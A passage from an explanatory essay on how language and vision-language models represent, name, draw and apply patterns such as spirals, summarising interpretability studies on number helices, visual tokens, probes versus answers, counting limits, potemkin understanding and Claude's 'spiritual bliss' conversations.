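where the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100, and C is a matrix that places these nine values in the model's activation space. The first term grows steadily with the number. Each cosine and sine pair goes round a circle, so with a period of 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 are at the same angle. With only one period, this would be an ordinary helix, like the staircase in the tower. With four, it is what Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix.

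The circles let a model add numbers by adding angles, as on a clock. On the circle with period 10, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is five tenths. Together they make 1.2 turns, the same position as two tenths of a turn, so the last digit of the sum is 2. The circle with period 100 places the sum at 12 hundredths of a turn.

To test whether the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. The full original activation raised the correct answer's logit (the raw score that a model converts into a probability) by up to 8.34. An activation built only from the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, and one built from the circles without the steadily growing term raised it by 6.83. A polynomial fit with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. Most of the effect on addition therefore comes from the circles,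 and little from the steady growth that makes the shape a helix.

The helix explains only part of what the models do with numbers. A general statistical summary of the activations, with the same number of dimensions, worked better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models' representations of numbers may contain further structure that these tasks use.

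Curves like these seem to arise whenever a model has to fit many ordered values into few dimensions. The counts in Claude run from 1 to 150, but six dimensions capture 95% of the variation in the average activations for these counts. A curve that bends back and forth can keep neighbouring values close and others apart in a small space, whereas a straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 values distinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced the shape in a simulation without language, where points on a sphere attracted their nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. They cite similar curves that other researchers found for colours, dates and the years of the twentieth century.

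Labels on features don't reliably prevent this confusion. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on models with downloadable weights, found that automatically written descriptions of features that track position in a line failed in some cases.

The risk is greatest with lists of coordinates. A model given the points (1,0), (0,2), (−3,0) from a spiral may represent the numbers on a helix, as it would when adding them, and it may do the same with the coordinates of a circle or a square. A researcher who found a helix in the activations would therefore learn something about how the model represents numbers, but not whether it had recognised the spiral.

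## From an internal state to a word

To name a pattern, a model has to turn its internal state for that pattern into a word. When it is shown a drawing of a spiral, it converts the pixels into vectors, which the layers of the language model process to produce the token "spiral". Several experiments have found that the activations during this process often distinguish shapes that the model's final answers confuse. Less of this information tends to be lost when the shapes have names.

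### How a picture becomes vectors

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder and a language model that were trained separately. The encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small network called the projector converts these into vectors that the language model can process alongside text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in Google's Gemma 3 4B. The encoder resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and pools the results into 256 vectors. These pass through the language model's 34 layers together with the text.

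Each of the 256 vectors corresponds to a square 56 pixels wide, a sixteenth of the picture's width. If a spiral fills the frame, most squares contain only a short arc or two. The encoder's attention layers carry information between patches, so a vector can reflect more than its own square, but the model still has to combine the pieces. This may be harder for large shapes. In *SemVink* (2025), vision-language models missed content hidden in an image when it was spread over 666 image tokens, but recognised it when shrinking the image reduced the number to six or ten. *SemVink* attributes the failure to background detail drawing the models' attention away from the overall structure.

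*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that about 40% of the vectors entering the language model were nearly the same whatever the picture showed, and that removing them did not harm performance. The rest carried the content, and a single vector could hold an object's identity, colour and shape at once.

### Where pictures begin to resemble words

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which the vectors for a picture come to resemble those for text. They connected a vision encoder to a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, and trained only a linear projector between them. Because the language model never changed, the projector had to fit pictures into representations the model already had for text.

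Venhoff and colleagues then applied SAEs trained on the language model's text activations to its activations for pictures. If such an SAE can reconstruct a picture's activation accurately from a few features, the model is probably representing the picture with the same features it uses for text. They measured the reconstruction error, the number of active features, and how often the labels of the strongest features matched something in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, which suggests that pictures and text are poorly matched in earlier layers.

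Wybitul, Rando and colleagues dispute this in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026). They took the activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average activation for 100 other words. Starting from a grey image, they adjusted the pixels until the image's activation at that layer pointed in nearly the same direction. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. With a hint about the category, it recognised more than half of the animal and activity images made from layer 1 activations. Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. It almost never recognised the images for famous people and nationalities, although adjusting the pixels may have failed to produce a suitable image even where the representations matched.

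*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) may reconcile the two results. It compared visual vectors with a large store of activations for words in sentences, taken from several layers. By GPT-5's judgement, 68% of the visual vectors had a word related to the picture among their five closest matches. The logit lens, which works best in late layers, found such a word for only 24%. Even at the language model's input, visual vectors were usually closest to text activations from middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16.

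If a picture enters the model in a form that text takes on only in the middle layers, the two will look mismatched in early layers even though the picture's content is already readable. Venhoff and colleagues would have found this mismatch because they compared pictures and text at the same layer. Wybitul and colleagues also compared them at the same layer, but first subtracted a baseline from each, which removes any constant difference between pictures and text.

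The depth also depends on the model's design. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) found that visual vectors moved towards the text vectors over successive layers when both entered the model together, but stayed apart from them in models that injected visual information at each layer. It is also unclear whether the resemblance to words affects the model's answers. Krojer and colleagues did not test this.

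### Separate components for pictures and text

Models often answer a question less accurately from a picture than from text containing the same information. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) investigates why, using five tasks that can be posed in either form. In one, the model had to count the bananas in a list of words or in a picture. The others involved sums, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

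One study looked for a circuit for the picture version and the text version of each task. A circuit here is a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserves at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. Across three models, the picture and text circuits shared only 18% of their components on average. The overlap was 38% at the position where the answer begins and 12% at the positions of the question, even though the question was worded the same way in both versions. It was close to zero at the positions of the picture or list.

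Two circuits can share few components and still do the same thing. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts that handle the question or the answer between the picture and text circuits, performance hardly changed, so the different components were doing equivalent work. But when they swapped the parts that process the picture or list, the circuits performed no better than with random components in their place.

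Nikankin and colleagues also found that a picture's activations became more similar to those of the matching text in later layers. By then, the model had already moved much of the picture's information to the question's positions. To make the later activations available sooner, they ran the model once, recorded the activations at the picture's positions in later layers, and inserted them into earlier layers during a second run. This raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about a third of the gap with text.

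The gain ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual questions to 17.8 for Pixtral on the mood of a scene. Some of it could come from the extra computation, but the same procedure helped less with text in 79% of cases. The gains reported are for the best combination of layers, so an arbitrary combination would probably help less. A similar experiment with drawn spirals could show whether a model that misses a spiral has a useful representation of it that forms too late.

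### Matching shapes with and without names

*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps a model if the thing it sees has a name. The model sees two pictures, with one item marked in the first and four in the second, and must choose which of the four matches the item in the first. The questions do not ask for a name. Guessing gives 25% accuracy.

They used three kinds of images. Some of the points marked in photographs had ordinary names, such as a bicycle's pedal, and others did not, such as the joint between two tubes of its frame. In drawings, they compared ten common shapes, including squares, circles and stars, with "squiggles", which are smooth curves through random points. They also compared the faces of celebrities that the model recognised with computer-generated faces of unknown people.

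The model either answered directly or reasoned in writing first. Shahgir and colleagues also used a probe that did not rely on the model's answer. At each layer, it compared the activations for the marked item with those for the four options and picked the most similar option. The table shows the percentage of correct matches for Qwen3VL-8B. The probe's figure is from its best layer.

| Material | Direct answer | After written reasoning | Probe |
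|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Points without names | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Common shapes | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Known faces | 83.9 | 85.2 | 92.8 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 63.8 | 74.1 |

The contrast is clearest for the drawings. The model matched common shapes almost perfectly by every method. On squiggles, the probe beat the direct answers by 29 points, so the activations contained much information that the answers did not reflect.

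Written reasoning made the squiggle answers worse by another 19.4 points. An example from the smaller Qwen3VL-2B suggests why. The model described a squiggle as having a "roof-like" top, then wrongly chose an option that it decided had the same feature. This strategy works well for a named part such as an aeroplane's nose cone, because the model can name the part in both pictures and compare the words. Two Gemma 3 models did gain two or three points from reasoning on squiggles, but they stayed more than 45 points below the probe.

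On the photographs, the probe's accuracy was about the same for the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3VL, but the accuracy of direct answers for named points rose from 36.6% to 53.8%. The versions have similar vision encoders, so the larger language models seem to make better use of nearly the same visual information.

The materials with names also differ from those without in other ways. A star and a circle differ more obviously than two squiggles do, and the models have probably seen far more stars and circles than squiggles. The probe also did worse on squiggles and unknown faces, so part of the disadvantage for these images was already present in the activations. For faces, the gap between the probe and the better of the two answers was almost the same for known people (7.6 points) and unknown people (8.4). The comparison alone therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from having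 a name.

### Words in the middle of the model

Shahgir and colleagues used the logit lens to see whether names appeared inside the model before it answered. For one patch of a star in Gemma 3 12B, the top word was unrelated to the picture until about layer 30. Words such as "triangle" and "pointed" then appeared, followed by "star" at about layer 34 and later "five", presumably for the star's five points. For a patch of a squiggle, the logit lens produced "legs".

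To test this on more than a few examples, they collected the top words for all the patches of each shape and measured how much the sets for two shapes differed:

D(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the two sets of words. If one shape gives "star", "pointed" and "polygon" and another gives "circle", "round" and "polygon", they share one of five words, so D is 0.8. The average D was higher for common shapes than for squiggles, including in the late layers, where the words begin to make sense. The words available to the model therefore differ more between common shapes than between squiggles, although this measurement does not show that the model uses them to choose an answer.

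### Teaching a name or teaching the comparison

If a missing name causes part of the trouble, giving the squiggles names should help. Shahgir and colleagues trained two smaller models to name ten squiggles, using questions about one picture at a time so that the models never practised matching shapes between pictures. The names were ordinary nouns such as "brick", human names such as "Mary", or random strings such as "0QK2Z2". The table shows how often the models then matched squiggles correctly when answering directly.

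| Names taught | Qwen3VL-2B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Ordinary nouns | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Even meaningless strings more than doubled the scores, so a name can help without carrying any knowledge about the shape. In its written reasoning, Qwen3VL-2B now called both the marked squiggle and the right option a stack of bricks, and matched them on that basis. The logit-lens words for different squiggles also became more distinct, and in this model the three kinds of name ranked in the same order for distinctness as for accuracy.

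The labels may not explain all of the improvement, because the probe's accuracy also rose after this training. Learning to name the squiggles seems to have made the visual activations themselves easier to tell apart.

In a separate experiment, Shahgir and colleagues trained the same two models directly on matching, with 1,000 pairs of pictures and no names. Both then matched 98.7% of new squiggles of the same complexity. They also improved on mazes, whose straight lines and right angles look nothing like the training shapes. On mazes of medium complexity, Qwen3VL-2B rose from 28.6% to 90.5% and Gemma 3 4B from 31.9% to 99.3%. Accuracy was lower on very complex shapes, at 61% to 63% for squiggles drawn through 100 points.

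Direct training probably worked better because it rewarded the comparison itself. A model that has learned to compare details can do so with shapes it has never seen, whereas ten learned names apply only to ten squiggles and omit most of their details. The logit lens supports this explanation. Qwen3VL-2B was more accurate after direct training than after learning ordinary nouns, even though the words for different squiggles were less distinct.

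Some of the improvement may be due to practice with the question format, since both models had been close to guessing on squiggles. To check this, Shahgir and colleagues asked Qwen3VL-2B to describe the differences between two scenes in its own words. Another model graded the answers out of ten, and the average rose from 4.5 to 5.1. The skill seems to carry over only modestly to other formats.

### Counts that a model cannot state

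Every number has a name, but a model may fail to connect a quantity with its name. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch to count characters in text up to 99 and black stones in pictures of a Go board up to 49. The board also held white stones, so the model could not judge by the total area covered. The model counted characters perfectly up to 99, but its accuracy on stones fell from 100% to zero at 50 stones. Its wrong answers tended to be 49, a small number such as 5, or nothing.

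To see whether the stones were still distinguishable inside the model, Pang and colleagues trained a probe to detect a black stone in the vector for a single board position. They then added up its results:

N = Σ f(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the vector for position i, and f is 1 if the probe detects a black stone there and 0 otherwise. The probe was trained only on boards with up to 49 stones, but the totals were correct for as many as 120.

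Pang and colleagues call this total the "hidden number", but they did the adding themselves. The probe shows that the model represents each stone, but doesn't show whether it represents how many there are. A second task gives better evidence of a sense of quantity. It involved deciding whether a board and a piece of text contained the same number of items, and for 50 to 99 stones the model was right more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. So it could at least roughly compare quantities that it could not name. Above 100, where it had not been trained on either format, it did no better than chance.

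A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B, showed a similar gap on small boards with up to 20 stones. Its answers became unreliable beyond about five stones, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 on average.

Yang and colleagues describe how a familiar association overrides visual evidence in Gemma 3. When shown a hand with six fingers, the model tends to answer "five". It has features involved in visual counting, but the features for "hand" strongly activate "five" and outweigh them.

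### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The usual objection to probes, that the model may never use the information they find, applies to these experiments to different degrees. The probe in the shape study has no trained parts, so it cannot have learned the matching task itself, which trained probes need controls to rule out. But the researchers choose which patches it compares and report the layer where it works best, and the model has neither advantage. The 86.1% for squiggles therefore measures what can be read from the activations under good conditions, which may be more than the model can use.

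Pang and colleagues tested more directly whether the model used the vectors, by masking those for one to five black stones. With up to four stones masked, the model's count almost always fell by exactly that number, and with five it did so about three quarters of the time. The model evidently relied on the vectors that the probe identified. However, the test used boards with fewer than 50 stones, where the model counted correctly, so it does not show that the model still used those vectors on larger boards, where it miscounted.

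After training on 1,000 examples, Qwen3VL-2B matched squiggles more accurately than the probe had before training. The visual information must therefore have been in a form that the language model could learn to use, though the model may not have been using it before.

A wrong answer therefore does not prove that the model lacks a representation. However, a probe alone cannot show that the model has one in Baker and colleagues' strictest sense, which requires the model to use it.

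A model may represent a pattern even when a probe for it does poorly. Shahgir and colleagues also asked models to match paintings by style. For painters it recognised, Qwen3VL-8B was right 73.0% of the time when it reasoned in writing first, while the probe reached 68.2%. Style is spread across a whole picture, so a probe that compares patches may miss it, and could miss a spiral for the same reason.

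### Spirals and patterns without names

English has a word for spirals, and the multiple-choice results on Bongard problem 16 suggest that several models connect drawings with it. A model should therefore be able to match one spiral with another fairly easily when the other options are a star, a square and a circle. The name doesn't help when every option is a spiral. If the model calls both clockwise and anticlockwise spirals "spiral", it can only guess when it compares names, much as the models did when they sorted the drawings in problem 16. It could also use the name "clockwise", but only after working out the direction of the curve.

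Wüst and colleagues examined only those models' answers, so the activations may still have distinguished the two directions. Short arcs look alike in both kinds of spiral, so a patch-by-patch comparison might miss the difference, and detecting it would probably require a probe trained on the whole image.

A correct name can also come from memory. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models kept the same answer to a familiar visual illusion even when changes to the picture made that answer wrong. The Fraser spiral is a well-known illusion in which concentric circles look like a spiral. A model could correctly answer "circles" because its training data describes the illusion, so a fair test would also include an altered version with a real spiral.

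When a pattern has no name, a model's answers are likely to reflect only part of what its activations contain. For example, a curve might wind outward for two turns, reverse direction, and wind outward for two more. A model might call it a spiral and then fail to distinguish it from an ordinary one, even if its activations differ for the two. Asking for a description first could worsen the model's performance, as it did for Qwen3VL-8B on squiggles. A matching question would be a better test, and so might a request to draw the curve, since some models can draw things they cannot describe. If the activations already distinguished the two curves, and teaching the model an invented word for the unnamed one then improved its matching, the missing name was probably part of the problem.

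## Producing, describing and applying a pattern as separate abilities

The squiggle and counting experiments found gaps between a model's answers and what a probe could detect in its activations. Similar gaps appear between abilities that a model shows in its output. It may draw a pattern it cannot describe, solve a puzzle with a rule that misses the pattern, or define a concept and then misapply it. People who have one of these abilities usually have the others, which is why a short exam can test a whole subject. Researchers have to test each ability separately in a language model, although some of the published gaps are smaller than they first appear.

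### Drawing without describing

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, trained Janus-Pro and Harmon, two models that generate both text and images, to draw pictures from made-up words. Each of the 840 pictures combined a shape, its position, a background colour and a background pattern. Every shape, position, colour and pattern had its own invented name, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle. The models trained on 80% of the combinations and then had to draw the rest, so they could not succeed by reproducing memorised pictures. Both drew the new combinations with high accuracy, and Janus-Pro put the shape in the right position about 97% of the time.

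The researchers then gave the models written multiple-choice questions about what the words meant, such as whether a word meant red, turquoise, yellow, green, blue or purple. Janus-Pro did best on shapes, scoring about 23% against a chance level of 14%. On positions, it scored below the chance level of 25%. That chance level implies only four position words, so a few consistent mix-ups could push the score below chance. The model was probably guessing, rather than having learned the positions backwards.

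Training changed only the language-model part of each system, so whatever the models learned about a "leamasifer" was stored in the part that writes text. They could use this knowledge to draw a triangle but not to answer a question about one.

The training may explain much of the gap, because it always went from a name to a picture and included no sentence saying that a leamasifer is a triangle. Aerni and colleagues compare the failure to the "reversal curse", an earlier finding that models trained on a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. The experiment therefore shows that a link between drawing and description does not form by itself, though the models might still be able to learn one.

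A similar gap appeared in a commercial product, ChatGPT-5. In August 2025, the researchers asked it to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them in writing. They graded the images and descriptions against the same checklists. The images failed about 6% of the items and the descriptions about 45%. For example, the model described Harry holding a wand on the second Harry Potter poster, where he actually holds a sword. The choice of posters favoured such a gap, because training data often includes famous posters but rarely detailed descriptions of them. The researchers also left out models that could not draw the posters accurately, so the result shows that the gap can be large, but not how common it is.

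Spirals are different because many texts describe what they look like. The gap is more likely to appear with details that people seldom write down. For example, most snail shells coil in the same direction, so a model trained on photographs might draw them correctly but guess when asked in writing which way they coil. Aerni and colleagues suggest letting models generate an image as part of their reasoning, so that a model could draw the shell and use the image to answer.

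### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also give a correct answer by using a rule that has little to do with the pattern. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such cases in models' answers to ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

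The researchers gave the puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, either as pictures or as text in which each digit stands for a colour. They asked each model for the new grid and the rule in words, and sorted the rules by hand. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle is about. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations but misses the concept, and an incorrect rule does not fit the demonstrations. The human answers came from an earlier study, in which people saw the puzzles as pictures.

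The table shows how often each solver produced the right grid and what kinds of rules the solver gave in those cases. The models could run Python code. The human row leaves out the 19% of rules that the researchers could not classify.

| Solver and input | Right grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
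| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| o3, pictures | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% |
| People, pictures | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

With text input, o3 scored slightly higher than people, but it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right, compared with about 9% for people.

One puzzle requires finding the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often and return the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. For example, this rule correctly returns the middle value of the row 5 5 3 5 5, where only 3 occurs once, and of 1 2 6, where all three values occur once and 2 is the second smallest. It fails on 2 1 6, where the middle value is 1 but the rule still returns 2. The digits are only labels for colours, so "second smallest" has no meaning in the picture. Claude's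 rule nevertheless gave the right grid in the actual puzzle, as did a very similar rule from Gemini.

The same could happen with the spiral (1,0), (0,2), (−3,0), (0,−4), (5,0). The non-zero number switches between the first and second coordinate each time, its size grows by one, and its sign changes after every second point. A model could use this rule to produce the correct next point, (0,6), without representing a centre or a turn. If the centre moved to (40, −7), none of the coordinates would be zero and the rule would fail.

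With pictures, by contrast, the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Counting all the puzzles, including those it got wrong, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the pictures and produced the right grid for 29%. Gemini stated the rule for 23.5% and produced the right grid for 5.8%. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place. On text, o3 produced the right grid for 76% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for about 57%. Grid accuracy alone would therefore overstate o3's use of the concepts on text and understate it on pictures. The picture results resemble those for the Bongard problems, where o1 often named the rule but could not sort the drawings.

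A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the grid more than 90% of the time in every condition they checked, so the rules were probably related to the models' answers. But when two rules lead to the same grid, a match does not show which one the model followed. The rules also varied between attempts. Across three runs of 48 test cases, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

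Sorting the rules also takes judgement. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. In one "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini recoloured cells that touched a background region connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this rule as unintended, a substitute for the idea of containment. But a mathematician might define "outside" in much the same way, as the region from which a path can reach the edge without crossing the shape. Some unintended rules may therefore be nearly as general as the intended ones.

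The comparison with humans is also uneven, because people never saw the digits and might have used number patterns if they had. To test how much models depend on the digits, Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?" in a preliminary experiment with GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled, accuracy fell from 77% and 81% in two runs with digits to 63% and 67% with symbols. The puzzles were otherwise identical, so some of the original success depended on the digits. The model may have used number patterns as shortcuts, or it may have had more practice with grids written as digits.

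### More tests per puzzle

A rule that misses the concept is more likely to fail when a puzzle has many test grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids each. Using new puzzles also reduces the risk that models have seen the answers in training. They tested recent models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. So on many puzzles, even the best model could solve some grids but not apply the rule reliably. The study deliberately left out the strongest commercial models, so its results do not show how well those would do.

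Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models' internal representations of the puzzles grouped mainly by the operation required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and much less by concepts such as "inside and outside". A model could therefore represent two puzzles about containment quite differently if one required recolouring and the other removal.

This suggests that a model's state while it continues a spiral might resemble its state while it continues a circle more than its state while it names a spiral. The model could still have a representation of spirals, because a large difference between tasks can hide a small part that they share, as with the function vectors for opposites.

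### Defining without applying

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them. Their argument starts from how exams work for people. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem. An examiner who sees a correct definition can therefore rule out that misunderstanding without asking for many poems.

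To make this precise, they describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" set S contains just enough questions that any person who answers them all correctly must have the correct interpretation. A model has potemkin understanding if

f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

In other words, it passes a test that would be sufficient for a person and still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

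In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, produce examples under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still got about 27.5% of the judgements wrong and failed about 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. The published rate for judgements is 0.55 because they doubled the error rate, for this task only, so that guessing would score 1.

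In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that did not rhyme, and then recognised that the word did not rhyme.

The averages combine subjects with very different error rates. DeepSeek-R1 misjudged 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of the examples of psychological bias. The bias examples were posts from an online forum, and the correct answer was the majority view of three hired psychologists on whether the writer showed, for instance, "naive cynicism". Some of the errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements. On production tasks, models did worse on game theory. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory task, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological bias. A game-theory task could require a payoff table in which all the numbers differ and an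 exact number of outcomes meet a condition. A person who understood the concept might well make mistakes on such a task too.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, rejects the assumption about people, arguing that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply and that others can give examples of a concept without being able to define it. The post also criticises the lack of a human baseline, although its author expects people would make fewer errors than the models. It objects to the doubling too, but halves all three rates, which makes the failures in production and editing look half as common as they were.

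Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the first objection. In a further analysis, they credited a model with understanding a concept only if it both defined the concept and classified some examples correctly. Performance on other examples was only modestly better under this stricter test. They also describe errors that they believe a person who understood the concept would not make. But without measurements of people, it is unclear how much larger the gap is in models than in people.

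In a further experiment, which needed no human comparison or outside judges, a model produced examples and non-examples of a concept and then judged each one in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%, compared with about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini and 2% for DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. By mid-2025, then, some models' judgements almost always matched what they had produced in this test.

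A model can be consistent and still be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 failed 39% of the production tasks and 52% of the editing tasks in the main experiment. A model could also draw concentric rings and call them a spiral every time it saw them.

### Applying a rule from its description

In the experiments on definitions, a model had to recall a concept's meaning while using it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) instead put unfamiliar rules in the prompt to test the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns in text, such as which words tend to occur together. The prompts described invented languages with features that are rare or absent in real ones and gave no examples of correct output. The researchers tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, a Llama 3 model without instruction training, and Qwen3 32B with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model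 answered 50 times per rule.

One test used letter pairs that are rare in English. In the first condition, the model wrote an ordinary English story. In the second, the prompt listed the rare pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. In the third, the prompt presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models were only repeating unusual letters from the prompt, the second and third conditions would give similar results. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was zero in the first condition, 0.2% in the second and 57% in the third. The Llama model showed no reliable difference between the second and third conditions.

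Another test asked models to put an extra, irrelevant verb, marked with the ending "-qw", beside each main verb. When the prompt also required the extra verb to be unrelated in meaning, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. This result is harder to explain by repetition, because the instruction specified how the meanings should relate but did not supply the verbs.

The translation tests are the most demanding. In one, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, while in the second language "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. Copying the endings would change the tense of every verb, so a model has to work out what each ending means before replacing it. The full task combined about 15 such requirements. Every model came closer to the correct translation than random strings did, which is easy to do, but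 some answers matched it exactly.

A harder version used mostly numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. These models followed an unfamiliar rule much better when the output looked somewhat like ordinary writing. GPT-5.2's lower scores on grids of symbols are consistent with this.

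Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that the models' behaviour depends on the meaning of the instructions. The exact translations are good evidence for this, because copying or repeating common word sequences would be very unlikely to produce them. But some successes were enough to refute the claim that models never go beyond surface patterns, so the models could still often fail to apply a concept. The researchers studied only the outputs, and do not claim to show how the models represent the rules or that the models understand them as people do.

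### Comparable gaps in people

These abilities can also be separate in people. Aerni and colleagues named their effect after aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language. They cite research on patients with optic aphasia, who can recognise an object by sight but cannot name it. They also cite "verbal overshadowing", an effect psychologists described in 1990, in which people who put a visual memory into words can become worse at recognising what they saw. Similarly, Qwen3VL-8B matched squiggles less accurately after reasoning about them in writing.

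These cases count against a strict rule that people always understand what they produce. Nouha Dziri of the Allen Institute for AI co-wrote a 2024 study in which GPT-4 and other models often could not answer questions about text and images that AI had generated. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* quotes her version of the rule, that for people understanding is a "prerequisite" for producing the correct text. But a student can recite a memorised definition without understanding it.

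The gaps in people and models may still differ in kind. Optic aphasia results from brain damage, so it shows that recognition and naming can separate but not that they often do. Most people can describe a film poster better than they can draw it, while ChatGPT-5 drew posters accurately and described them badly. Someone who assumed that models have human weaknesses might therefore overestimate a model that drew a spiral accurately, by taking the drawing as proof that it could also describe the spiral.

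## Why models write about spirals unprompted

Models also bring up spirals when nobody has mentioned them, whereas in the experiments so far a researcher chose the pattern. In 2025, pairs of Claude models sent each other spiral symbols, and some ChatGPT users posted long texts in which the chatbot treated "the Spiral" as an almost religious idea. Producing the word is the least demanding of the five abilities that "recognising spirals" can mean, and a model may produce it for several reasons that have little to do with the shape.

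### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's tests and behaviour, describes conversations in which researchers connected two instances of the model with almost no instructions beyond phrases such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90% of these conversations, the instances soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other at length, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this.

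The researchers counted the words and emoji in 200 of these conversations, each 30 turns long. "Consciousness" appeared in every one, about 96 times on average, and "dance" appeared in 99% of them, about 60 times on average. "Spiral" is not among the twelve words that Anthropic lists. The cyclone emoji, which looks like a small blue spiral, ranks eleventh of the twelve listed emoji by the number of conversations that contained it. The table shows some of these emoji, with totals calculated from the published averages.

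| Emoji | Conversations that contained it | Total uses (approximate) | Most uses in one conversation | Share of total from that conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 💫 Dizzy star | 65.5% | 5,900 | 511 | 9% |
| 🙏 Folded hands | 42.5% | 2,620 | 136 | 5% |
| 🌊 Wave | 21% | 460 | 120 | 26% |
| 🌀 Cyclone | 16.5% | 3,000 | 2,725 | 91% |
| 🌈 Rainbow | 15% | 200 | 41 | 20% |

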